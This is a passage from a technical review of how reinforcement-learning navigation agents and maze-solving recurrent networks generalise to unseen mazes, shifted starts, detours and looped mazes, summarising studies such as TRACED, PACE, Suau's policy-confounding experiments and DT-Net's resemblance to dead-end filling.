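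These two mazes also differ from the training mazes in a way that makes the test harder to interpret. The program that generated the training mazes used depth-first search, which normally produces perfect (loop-free) mazes, so the agent had probably never had to choose between a shorter and a longer route. It could remember a layout well and still lack a rule for this choice.

The experiments cover one network design, one training algorithm and at most 1,000 maps, so they do not show that reinforcement learning in general cannot produce map use. A larger memory, more training or a reward that depends more on remembering might have changed the result. For example, the blind agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues learned by reinforcement to use a long memory in unseen buildings.

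### Known places and new buildings

A new trip in a familiar building is an intermediate case between a familiar trip and an unseen building. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) tested all three cases with recurrent agents in simulated indoor scenes. One agent learned by reinforcement with PPO, and another learned to imitate a planner's shortest paths. Both received the goal's direction and distance at every step, so unlike Dhiman and colleagues' agent, they never had to search for the goal.

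With four training buildings, the imitating agent succeeded on about 96% of trips it had practised but did worse on new ones. The PPO agent succeeded on 96.75% of new trips in the same buildings and also did better than the imitating agent in 14 unseen buildings. Doubling the number of example paths nearly closed the gap in SPL, but not in success rate. Song suggests that the PPO agent can combine pieces of earlier attempts, including failed ones, into new routes. The imitating agent may also have done worse because it saw only perfect paths and never practised recovering from a mistake.

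Training in four buildings instead of one improved both agents' results in unseen buildings but worsened them in the training buildings. Song's explanation is that similar trips in different buildings can have different best paths, which interfere with one another in the network. If so, an agent trained in many environments loses some of its knowledge of each one unless its network is large enough to hold them all.

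### Unseen grid mazes and training curricula

Much of the later work on unseen mazes concerns which mazes to train on. In unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a program called the teacher chooses or generates training mazes to suit the agent's current ability. Many teachers select mazes with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's actual return. The best possible return is usually unknown, so they estimate it.

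Random mazes can lack situations that an agent needs to practise. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to grid mazes. In most random mazes the agent can reach the goal without using the door, so it can learn to ignore the key, a shortcut that fails when the door blocks the only route. In eight test mazes that required the key, agents trained by replaying random mazes did extremely poorly when either of the two usual estimates of regret was used to choose which mazes to replay. A new estimate, which favours mazes where the agent's prospects were better than its eventual result, greatly improved their performance. Combining this estimate with a teacher that builds each maze as the agent explores it gave the best results, but training took about four times as long.

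The standard tests use MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid environments. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with training mazes that measure 15 by 15 tiles and contain up to 60 randomly placed wall blocks. The agent sees a 5-by-5 patch of tiles and knows which way it is facing, but not where the goal is. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has 250 steps to reach the goal. The 12 test mazes have more regular structures, such as the grid of rooms in SixteenRooms and the long corridors in Labyrinth.

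TRACED is a teacher that estimates a maze's difficulty by adding two errors: the amount by which the agent's results exceed its forecasts, and the error of a separate network that predicts the agent's next observation. It also favours a maze if training on it seems to help with others, judged by whether their estimated difficulty falls afterwards. Cho and colleagues compared it with random training mazes and with ACCEL, an earlier teacher that makes small edits to mazes it has already used. The table shows the share of attempts that reached the goal after 10,000 training updates, averaged over ten training runs.

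| Unseen maze | Random training mazes | ACCEL | TRACED |
|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 40% | 76% | 53% |
| FourRooms | 32% | 46% | 46% |
| SmallCorridor | 30% | 37% | 49% |
| Labyrinth | 10% | 60% | 93% |
| Maze | 2% | 41% | 70% |
| Medium perfect maze | 6% | 41% | 64% |
| Average of all 12 mazes | 23% | 54% | 66% |

The choice of training mazes clearly matters, since agents trained on random mazes almost never solved some of the test mazes. But the standard errors for single mazes reach 15 percentage points, and no method is best in every maze. After 20,000 updates, agents trained on random mazes solved SmallCorridor 74% of the time, while those trained with ACCEL solved it 22% of the time. Agents trained with a third teacher, which replays random mazes with high estimated regret, had an average solve rate of 65% after 20,000 updates, about the same as TRACED after 10,000.

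Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, instead score a training maze by how much the agent's network changes when it trains there. Let J be the expected return in the maze, θ the network's weights and α a small step size. A plain gradient step changes the weights by Δθ = α∇J, and the improvement in return is then approximately

∇J · Δθ = ‖Δθ‖² / α

The teacher can therefore estimate the improvement from the change in weights, without running the agent again. The formula is an approximation, partly because PPO does not take plain gradient steps.

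On 12 unseen mazes, PACE had an interquartile mean of 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best competing method. This measure leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of results, so it can hide mazes where an agent usually fails. Yuan and colleagues also report an average shortfall of 17.2 percentage points from a perfect score, which implies an ordinary mean of about 83%.

Results from different studies are hard to compare even when the mazes have the same names. Every method Yuan and colleagues tested solved FourRooms in more than 84% of attempts, while no method Cho and colleagues tested exceeded 61%. Yuan and colleagues used a recurrent agent, but Cho and colleagues do not make clear whether theirs has a memory.

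Both groups also ran tests in perfect mazes much larger than the 15-by-15-tile training mazes. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, TRACED reached the goal in 27% of attempts and PACE in 72.3%. At 100 by 100 tiles, no method in Cho and colleagues' comparison exceeded 14%.

These agents may not have used a map. If walls and corridors are one tile wide, a maze of 51 by 51 tiles has 25 × 25 = 625 cells. A complete wall-following tour takes 2 × 624 = 1,248 moves between cells, or about 2,500 steps plus turns. A wall-follower would usually reach the goal within the 3,000 steps that Yuan and colleagues allowed. These tests also end when the agent reaches the goal, so it never has to find the goal again. They measure exploration but don't show whether the agent could use what it had learned about the maze.

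### A shorter route the agent has never travelled

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tested how an agent uses remembered experience without requiring it to explore. The agent is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It receives its current location and a record of someone else's walk through an environment, including any reward on the way, and chooses a move. Its weights do not change during the test, so it can learn where the reward is only from the record.

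In one set of environments, the agent moves on an open 5-by-5 grid. Each cell has a ten-number code that is new in every environment, so the agent cannot recognise a cell from training. For the test, Fang and Rajan gave the agent a record of a roundabout path from the start to the goal. The agent took the shortest route in more than 60% of cases, often through cells missing from the record. Random moves would have produced the shortest route in 2% of cases.

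Fang and Rajan then examined how the network chose its moves. They could use the network's internal activity to work out each cell's position on the grid and the angle from the agent to the goal. Hiding parts of the record from the network's middle layer made the network's choices worse only if those parts were near the agent or the goal. Hiding the steps in between made little difference, which is evidence against the agent planning a path cell by cell. Fang and Rajan conclude that the agent works out the direction of the goal and moves that way.

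That rule works well on an open grid, where nothing blocks the direct route, but it would fail in a U-shaped pocket. The experiment shows that the agent can place unfamiliar cells on a familiar grid and find a new route between them, but not whether it would adapt to walls, because every training and test grid had the same open layout.

A second set of environments did have unseen layouts. These were branching mazes in which each location leads to up to two others further from the entrance. Fang and Rajan trained the transformer on mazes with some branches missing and tested it on the complete maze of 127 locations. It could find the reward when the record contained only a few examples of reaching it. It mainly moved back towards the entrance, unless it was on the path from the entrance to the reward. It has to move away from the entrance at only six locations, and it marks the relevant parts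 of the record.

This rule works in any maze of this kind, but such mazes have no loops, so they cannot test whether the agent prefers the shorter route. The open grid lets the agent choose between routes, but its layout never changes. Neither test requires the agent to learn an unfamiliar layout and then choose between routes through it.

### Memory kept between trials

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent to make repeated trips through each maze. The mazes are 10-by-10 grids in which about 30% of the cells are obstacles, and the agent sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its memory, much as in Dhiman and colleagues' experiment.

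The training differs more. Li and Liu used an evolutionary method that creates 100,000 slightly altered copies of a network in each generation, tests them in 200 new mazes and shifts the network towards the more successful copies. A copy's score depends on the length of its last successful trip, so a long first search does not lower the score if it leads to a short final route. Dhiman and colleagues' agent, by contrast, had less time to collect rewards if it spent longer exploring. Li and Liu's scoring therefore directly rewards exploring first and using memory later.

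The agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unseen mazes, and its final routes had an optimality of 0.92, where 1 is the shortest possible. The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so this shows success with new layouts but not with a new kind of maze. The ratio of first to later search times would measure how much the agent improved after its first trip, which the final score does not show.

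Changing the agent's memory directly gives better evidence that the agent uses it. Li and Liu took the internal states that accompanied the best route through a maze and copied them into the agent. The agent then typically settled on a successful route in about 50 steps, compared with about 250 without them. The improvement remained when they randomised the rest of the agent's memory, but disappeared when they randomised the part most closely related to the route.

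## Unfamiliar starts and forced detours

An agent with enough memory for a task can learn not to rely on it. If it takes the same path in every episode, it can infer from its position what it would otherwise have to remember, such as whether it has already picked up a key. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. The agent's own behaviour creates the regularity behind this learned shortcut, so varying the goal or the signals in training does not necessarily remove it. The shortcut fails when an unfamiliar start or a forced detour takes the agent off its usual path.

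### The Frozen T-Maze

The Frozen T-Maze is a small grid maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal that tells it which goal is correct. After that it sees only its own location, but its input includes its last 10 observations, so it still has access to the signal. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and loses 0.1 points for every step.

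1. Early in training, the agent wanders and visits most cells after either signal. Its location reveals little about the signal, so it needs both to choose a goal.
2. The agent settles on one shortest path for each signal. It goes up from the start after green and down after purple, and the two paths do not overlap.
3. From the second step on, its location reveals the signal. On the upper path, the signal must have been green, so the agent can ignore it and still collect every reward.
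4. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze moves the agent from one path to the other. After a green signal, the agent is now on the path that has always led to the purple goal, and it can no longer choose correctly.

To check this explanation, Suau and colleagues changed only the signal in the agent's input, from green to purple, and measured how much the agent's choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap strongly affected choices in the top-right cell. This effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The agents had therefore learned to use the signal late in the maze and then stopped using it there. This makes a missing ability an unlikely explanation. A perception fault is also unlikely because the correct signal was still in the input.

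### Prediction and intervention

The formal definition compares two predictions. Let s be the full state, including everything the agent has observed so far, and let Φ(s) be the part of it that the agent uses, which is called its representation. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or

P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

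R is the reward, s′ is the next state and P is a probability. The left-hand sides are predictions from states the agent reaches under its own policy. The do-operator, which denotes an intervention in causal inference, here means setting the representation to a given value and considering every state that matches it, including states the policy never visits.

If the agent uses only its location, the predicted reward at the green goal is +1, because under its own policy it gets there only after a green signal. If an experimenter places the agent at the green goal, the signal could have been either colour, so the reward could be +1 or −1. These predictions differ, so the policy confounds the location-only representation. If the agent uses both location and signal, the predictions agree. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever part of the information the task requires in general is enough along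 the agent's own path, the policy confounds that reduced representation.

A confounded representation can also contain irrelevant information. In another example, an agent always starts in the same cell and can see both its location and a clock. Once its moves are fixed, the step number determines its position, so the agent can choose every move by the clock, which is equivalent to following the stored route.

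### Key2Door and Diversion

The other two tests use the same idea. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other end. It sees its location but not whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so it already has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key, and an agent that relies on its location goes straight to the door.

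Diversion has two rows of cells, and the agent's observation has seven digits for the column and one for the row. The best route in training stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row digit. In the test, an obstacle in the middle forces the agent into the bottom row. The agent's failure there does not depend on memory, because the observation shows its exact position.

The ice and the obstacle are new, but the situations they lead to were possible in training. An agent in the original T-Maze could have changed paths by itself, and an agent in Diversion could have walked along the bottom row. Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such situations out-of-trajectory generalisation, to distinguish it from coping with a changed world. They give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee by the corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked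 one day, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy. The robot has been in the printer room before, though never on a coffee errand, whereas a wet floor would be a new condition.

### Old experience, noise and PPO's updates

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and deep Q-learning (DQN) and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. PPO learns from the current policy's experience and then discards it, in this case after every 128 steps. DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from a mixture of old and new.

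In all three environments, PPO's score in the test version rose with its training score, then fell once the agent had committed to a path. DQN performed optimally in both versions with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but its test score fell when the buffer held only 10,000. DQN's random exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer contained nothing from that period, while the large buffer still had all of it.

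A more varied buffer also helped in a test with more starting positions. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents from 40 starting states and tested them from 40 new ones. It reports that agents with more varied buffers did better from the new starts, although their training scores were about the same. In one of its test sets, only the agent's location and direction differed from training.

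Random moves can have a similar effect. When random actions replaced 20% of PPO's choices in the Frozen T-Maze, its test score no longer fell. DQN also coped with a small buffer if it kept making 10% of its moves at random. Noise helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door. Figures in a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest a reason. In a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key, an agent that moves entirely at random lacks the key on 16.8% of its visits to the cell beside the door. An agent that makes 80% of its moves correctly lacks the key on only 0.3% of those visits. Moderate noise therefore produces very few examples of the test situation.

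The follow-up also shows that PPO's weakness depends on a detail of how programmers implement it. PPO normally adjusts the network according to an action's advantage:

A = Q − V

Q is the expected total reward after the action, and V is the average expected reward over all situations that the agent represents the same way. The table gives Suau's values for moving right, towards the door, when the agent uses only its location.

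| Share of moves that are correct | Visits without the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Q is 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. An agent that learns from Q alone is reinforced just as strongly each time it opens the door, and soon nearly all its experience comes from these visits. If it learns from advantages instead, a routine success has almost no effect, while a rare attempt without the key produces a large correction. But most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes this difference.

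PPO agents trained without advantage rescaling did well in both the training and test versions of all three environments. Agents that learned from Q-values did poorly in the test versions, as did PPO agents trained with rescaled advantages in Key2Door. Larger batches helped in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

Suau and colleagues designed these environments as teaching examples and did not try to measure how often policy confounding occurs in realistic tasks. The follow-up used the same three environments, so it does not show how common the problem is in such tasks either.

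### Moving the start to another room

Larger grid worlds show similar drops, although their cause is less certain. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to imitate expert demonstrations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of grid and task. They tested it on the same grids and tasks but started the agent in different rooms, all of which the policy could reach after imitation training alone. The table shows success from the usual starts, then from the moved starts.

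| Task | Imitation only | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 70.4% → 65.0% | 89.6% → 82.7% | 89.2% → 15.3% | 92.4% → 88.7% |
| Goto | 34.2% → 30.2% | 73.0% → 41.3% | 46.2% → 21.1% | 80.2% → 60.6% |
| Pickup | 21.4% → 15.2% | 39.8% → 22.0% | 33.4% → 12.5% | 63.2% → 33.4% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% → 20.0% | 45.4% → 19.3% | 32.2% → 16.6% | 47.0% → 30.6% |
| Bosslevel | 20.6% → 23.8% | 33.4% → 22.5% | 38.8% → 26.6% | 45.2% → 34.3% |

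In Four Rooms, PPO and the older, simpler algorithm REINFORCE performed almost equally from the usual starts but differed by 67 points from the moved ones, so a test using only the usual starts would have missed the gap. PPO also did far worse from the moved starts than the imitation policy it was trained from. The network had therefore been able to handle those starts and lost that ability during further training.

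Polychromic PPO scores runs in groups of four, multiplying their average reward by a measure of how many visit different sets of rooms. A group of identical runs scores zero even if every run succeeds. The method also restarts the agent from points partway through an episode, so its advantage may come partly from practising from more starting points. Hamid and colleagues' scores do not show what information the PPO agent had stopped using. An input swap like the one in the Frozen T-Maze could show whether the cause was policy confounding or a memorised series of moves.

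### Taking over from another agent

An experimenter can also create an unfamiliar start by letting something other than the tested policy control the first part of the episode. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes making the agent take several random actions or placing it midway through another agent's run.

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) applied the second method to 160 agents that control simulated walking robots. They took states from one agent's most successful runs and had another agent continue from there. The task is to walk without falling, so it tests movement but not route-finding.

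On a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed when started from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. The agents that had reached those states failed from 3.9% of them, so nearly all the states were recoverable. For SAC, an algorithm that encourages varied actions, the figures were 38.0% and 0.9%. Each agent kept its balance with its own posture and often fell when it took over from an agent with a different one. On a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, PPO's failure rate was only 3.5%.

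Training from a wider range of states helped. Lan and colleagues restarted SAC agents from states in the agents' own earlier runs, choosing from five candidates the state where the agent's estimated reward was lowest. This reduced the humanoid failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% without harming performance from the normal start. Choosing states at random reduced it only to 19.7%. Training from the states of a single other agent raised it to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent being trained adapted too closely to the other agent.

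Suau and colleagues regard these falls as a simple form of policy confounding. An agent that always holds the same posture may rely on features of that posture that are irrelevant to balance. But the agent may also fall because it never learned to move from other postures.

### Blocked routes and pushes

In *Navigating Beyond Instructions*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings, each represented as a graph of connected viewpoints. They blocked one connection on the described route and edited the images to show an obstacle there, always leaving another way round.

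In buildings not used for training, blocking one connection reduced the success rate of the agent HAMT from 65% to 34%, and that of another agent, DUET, from 72% to 44%. With three connections blocked, the rates fell to 16% and 23%. The test changes several things at once, since the agent's directions no longer match the building and the average route grows from about 6 viewpoints to 8 when one connection is blocked.

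Training on blocked routes helps separate these causes. After this training, DUET reached 67% with one blocked connection and 72% on the original routes, so a lack of suitable practice explains most of its earlier drop. HAMT reached only 51% with one blocked connection, compared with 67% on the original routes. Unlike DUET, HAMT does not build a map of the viewpoints it has seen, so it may lack an ability that detours require. DUET also received a marker on its map for the place behind the obstacle, but this accounted for only about 3.5 points of its improvement.

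A robot pushed off a stored route can return to it if it keeps comparing its position with the route. In *Collision-Free Is Not Enough*, Sun, Pong and Wang (2026) had a person drive a robot with wheeled legs along a course of stairs and ledges, then stored the path. In simulation, a robot pushed 1.2 metres off the path steered back to it and completed 75.7% of segments, about the same as the 77.4% without a push. The system does not use a learned navigation policy.

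Much smaller deviations can matter too. The robot's fixed climbing movement works only if the robot reaches a ledge within about 10 centimetres and 10 degrees of a workable approach. With ordinary path-following and errors in the estimated position, 24.1% of disturbed approaches met those limits. The share rose to 88.6% when the robot slowed down, checked its alignment before the ledge and tried again if necessary.

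### Starts beside a wall

Starting next to a wall may block an agent's usual first move. If the blocked move changes neither the agent's position nor its observation, a reactive agent that always takes its highest-rated action will repeat that move until time runs out.

Agents that follow written directions can get stuck against obstacles. Some simulators let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) reports that agents succeeded less often without sliding. Adding a guard that blocks moves likely to cause a collision recovered 49–81% of the loss. For all but one agent, at least 93% of the guard's net gain came from episodes in which the agent had been stuck. Starting an agent beside a wall could cause the same problem on the first step, although these agents were not deliberately started there.

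The wall also changes the sensor readings. Suppose a laser scanner sends 1,200 evenly spaced beams in a full circle and its centre is 25 centimetres from a long, straight wall. A beam at angle θ from the perpendicular travels 0.25/cos θ metres to the wall, so the 400 beams within 60 degrees of the perpendicular all give readings under 50 centimetres. At 1 metre from the wall, no reading would be that short. A policy that has rarely received so many short readings may respond badly even if the way out is simple.

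Training often makes these readings rare. *DCLP++* (2026), for example, requires 50 centimetres of clearance for starts inside its arena. Most training programs also end the episode after a collision and move the robot to a new start. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that these resets keep the robot from practising in difficult spots, and they allow it several collisions before a full reset. *SEA-Nav* (2026) sometimes returns a four-legged robot to its state about two seconds before a crash. Both methods give the robot more practice near obstacles, but a test with the usual free space around each start would not show whether it can navigate from a start beside a wall.

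No published study appears to vary the clearance at the start while keeping the rest of the task the same. Comparisons between starting points usually change other things too. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), a robot searching for objects succeeded in 19 of 33 trials from one position and 11 of 33 from another. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the gap is 24 percentage points with a 95% margin of about ±23. In successful trials, the robot detected the object after a median of 3 steps from the better position and 35 from the other, so visibility may explain the gap.

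A direct test would use pairs of starts on the same map, for example 5 and 50 centimetres from a wall, with the same goal and similar path lengths. A reference planner would confirm that the robot has room to move and turn at both. If the policy fails only at the closer start, the experimenter can drive the robot away from the wall and then hand over control. If the policy then succeeds, the fault would lie in its first few moves. The experimenter could also look for ordinary episodes in which the robot gets equally close to a wall on its own. If the policy succeeds in those episodes but fails when it starts in the same position with the same sensor readings, distance to the wall cannot fully explain the failure, and the policy probably relies on what normally happens before the robot gets there.

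## Loops and open starts in networks that solve whole mazes

Some neural networks receive an image of a complete maze and return an image of the path through it. They never move through the maze, so they are not navigation policies in the strict sense, but they can be used to test path-finding without exploration. The image shows every wall, so a wrong answer cannot come from a noisy sensor or a forgotten junction. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two such networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, which could solve mazes far larger than their training mazes. Both made mistakes even in small mazes when the start position changed or the maze contained loops.

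### DT-Net and PI-Net

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the maze-solving task. Walls are black, open squares are white, and two coloured squares mark the start and the goal. The network labels each pixel as on or off the path, and an answer counts only if every pixel is right. Knutson and colleagues accept any shortest valid path.

Maze sizes in this task count both the cells and the squares between them. The square between two neighbouring cells is white for a passage and black for a wall. A 9-by-9 maze has 5 × 5 = 25 cells, and a 99-by-99 maze has 50 × 50 = 2,500.

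*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced DT-Net. Its core is a small block of layers that runs repeatedly on its own output. The block also receives the original maze image at every iteration, so information about the maze is never lost. During training, the block ran for a random number of iterations, then had to improve the resulting partial solution over another random number of iterations. This discouraged behaviour tied to a particular iteration number. Training used at most 30 iterations, but a test can use thousands.

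PI-Net comes from Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. It also applies one block repeatedly, but it aims for a fixed point, an internal state z that the block leaves unchanged:

z = f(x, z)

Here x is the maze image and f is the block. "PI" stands for path independence, which means that the network reaches the same final internal state whatever state it starts from. The "path" is the sequence of internal states, not the route through the maze. For example, repeatedly replacing a number u with (u + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any starting value, while repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting value. Anil and colleagues found that networks with more path independence made better use of extra iterations on problems harder than those in training.

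### Why larger mazes looked like proof of an algorithm

Bansal and colleagues trained their networks only on 9-by-9 mazes. The best networks solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes and 74% of 201-by-201 mazes. Most failures on the largest mazes were tiny. Of 100 test images, 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven.

Knutson and colleagues confirmed the result with 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9-by-9 to 99-by-99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all of them. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59-by-59 and less accurate beyond that. Its score depended on a memory setting in the numerical program that searches for the fixed point. PI-Net failed on every 49-by-49 maze with what seems to have been the original setting, so they raised the setting. Some of PI-Net's remaining errors in large mazes may therefore come from the search program rather than the rule the network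 learned.

A simple local step, repeated until the path is complete, could explain these scores. Stored solutions cannot, since a 99-by-99 maze has 100 times as many cells as any training maze. Two interventions by Bansal and colleagues supported the idea of a repeated local step. When they erased DT-Net's internal state after it had solved a maze, it solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, it still solved the maze in the image. They concluded that the network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm".

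They also suggested that their networks scale because the internal state settles at a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues checked this by running both networks for 3,000 iterations and examining the next 400. PI-Net always settled. DT-Net solved every maze but usually alternated between two states. It did so in 79 of 100 mazes at the smallest size and in at least 88 of 100 at each larger size up to 59-by-59. A network can therefore solve mazes without settling, and settling does not guarantee a correct answer.

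Like the training mazes, these larger mazes never had loops, and their start was always a dead end. A rule that works in mazes of any size can still depend on both of these properties.

### Two new shifts

To break these regularities one at a time, Knutson and colleagues used the maze generator that Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) describe in *maze-dataset*.

The first shift allows open starts. In training, the start had exactly one open neighbour, a neighbouring cell that the path could enter. In the shifted mazes, the start can be almost any cell, including a corridor cell with two open neighbours or a junction with three or four. The maze still has no loops, so there is only one correct path.

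The second shift raises percolation above zero. The generator builds a perfect maze and then opens each remaining wall with probability p. A 9-by-9 maze has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells, 24 joined by passages and 16 separated by walls. At p = 0.1, the generator opens 1.6 of those walls on average, and each opening creates a loop. Larger mazes have more walls, so the same p gives them more loops.

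### Dead-end filling by hand

In dead-end filling, the solver fills in every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until no such cell remains. The method needs a view of the whole maze, so it is no use to a robot that has to enter a dead end to discover it.

This small perfect maze has nine cells, and the lines are passages.

```
A — B — C
|   |   |
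D   E   F
    |
G — H — I
```

Suppose the start is D and the goal is I. Four cells have one open neighbour: D, F, G and I. The first round fills F and G but leaves the start and the goal open. C now has only one open neighbour, B, so the second round fills C. Each remaining cell between D and I has two open neighbours, so the process stops. The unfilled cells are D, A, B, E, H and I, which form the only path.

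The table shows what happens when the maze has a loop or an open start.

| Maze | First round fills | Second round fills | Cells left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from D to I | F, G | C | D, A, B, E, H, I |
| Wall between E and F opened | G | None | D, A, B, C, F, E, H, I |
| Original, but starting at A | D, F, G | C | A, B, E, H, I |

Opening the wall between E and F creates a ring of B, C, F and E. Every cell in the ring has at least two open neighbours, so the method never fills any of them. The result contains the shortest path but also the detour through C and F, so it counts as wrong. A ring at the end of a side branch would also stay unfilled, along with the corridor leading to it. Like wall-following, dead-end filling is certain to work only in mazes without loops.

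On 9-by-9 mazes, a network that followed dead-end filling exactly would therefore be right only when none of the 16 walls had been opened, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁶. Its accuracy would be 85% at p = 0.01, 44% at p = 0.05 and 19% at p = 0.1.

When the start is A, the method again leaves only the correct path. A has two open neighbours, but one of them, D, is now an ordinary dead end, and the first round fills it.

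### Accuracy with open starts and loops

When starts were chosen at random and could be open, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and from 100% to 94% for PI-Net. Each figure comes from 100 mazes, so the 95% Wilson intervals are about 63% to 80% for DT-Net and 87% to 97% for PI-Net. Accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours. Some of the random starts would still have been dead ends, which DT-Net handles well, so its failure rate at open starts is probably above 28%. Extra iterations did not fix the errors.

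Loops caused a steep fall in both networks' accuracy. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not change its answers.

Knutson and colleagues noticed that DT-Net's wrong answers still contained the loops, which dead-end filling also leaves in. They ran both methods on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, all with dead-end starts, and the outputs matched in 98.8% of cases. The matches in mazes with loops are much stronger evidence that DT-Net behaves like dead-end filling, because there it reproduced the algorithm's mistakes. A match in a perfect maze is weak evidence, since every correct method gives the same path. PI-Net's outputs often looked similar to those of dead-end filling but had pieces missing, so few matched exactly.

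The intermediate steps also suggest dead-end filling. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* trained a network designed by Bansal and colleagues on 9-by-9 mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations in a 33-by-33 maze. The network first marked dead ends as off the path, and the marks then spread back along the corridors. At a junction, they seemed to spread further only after all branches but one were marked. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a similar network that, at each step, discards cells with one remaining neighbour, except for the start and the goal. The first account rests on one maze, but it adds some evidence that the resemblance to dead-end filling goes beyond the final answer.

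### Where DT-Net departs from dead-end filling

If DT-Net used dead-end filling, it would fail on loops as it does, but it would have solved every one of the mazes with open starts that it failed. It must therefore have learned a rule that gives the same results as dead-end filling when the start is a dead end but can give different results when it is not.

The network might follow a rule that marks every open square beside the start as part of the path. This was always correct in training, because the start had only one exit. At an open start, the rule would also mark the beginning of a wrong branch. The plots of the 33-by-33 maze suggest a mechanism for this. Their author thinks that positive marks spread outwards from the start and the goal.

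Two observations fit this explanation. The networks' mistakes are often in the start cell or right beside it, and the share of failures stays about the same in larger mazes, as it would if most errors began at the start instead of building up along the path. But some answers lack large parts of the path, and Knutson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the failures. DT-Net also solves many mazes with open starts, so it does not always mark every exit.

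Both failures fit the definition of a learned shortcut. A perception fault is unlikely because the image shows the whole maze accurately. The case for a shortcut is weaker for loops, because every training maze had exactly one path, so the training data never showed that the network should prefer the shortest of several. "Return the shortest path" and "return whatever remains after removing dead ends" described the training task equally well. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failure on loops may be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Open starts do not have this ambiguity, because the maze still has only one path.

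### Retraining with some loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 100,000 mazes, all 9-by-9, at six percolation values from 0 to 0.99. They used three designs: DT-Net; IT-Net, a simpler fixed-point network; and FF-Net, an ordinary 30-layer network that cannot run extra iterations. They tested every network on 1,000 mazes at each combination of size and percolation.

Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. Knutson and colleagues call this increase very small, but it would have put a loop in roughly 15,000 of the 100,000 training mazes, since the probability that at least one of 16 walls opens is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. DT-Net therefore failed earlier mostly because of its training, not because its design couldn't handle loops.

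Despite the improvement, networks trained on mazes with more loops became worse at solving larger mazes, the ability that had made the original DT-Net remarkable. Their outputs also no longer resembled dead-end filling or any other algorithm that Knutson and colleagues could identify. Performance mostly declined as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. The retrained networks had learned to handle some loops without finding a general method for mazes with loops.

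Among the networks trained without loops, an IT-Net solved looped mazes best, so training data alone did not determine performance. In one example, it chose a single valid route of length 11, where the shortest had length 8. Such differences between networks should be treated with some caution, because the reported computing time suggests only one training run for each design and percolation value. The results also cover only size and percolation, so they do not show whether training with open starts would remove the failure they cause.

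### A cellular automaton on mazes from another generator

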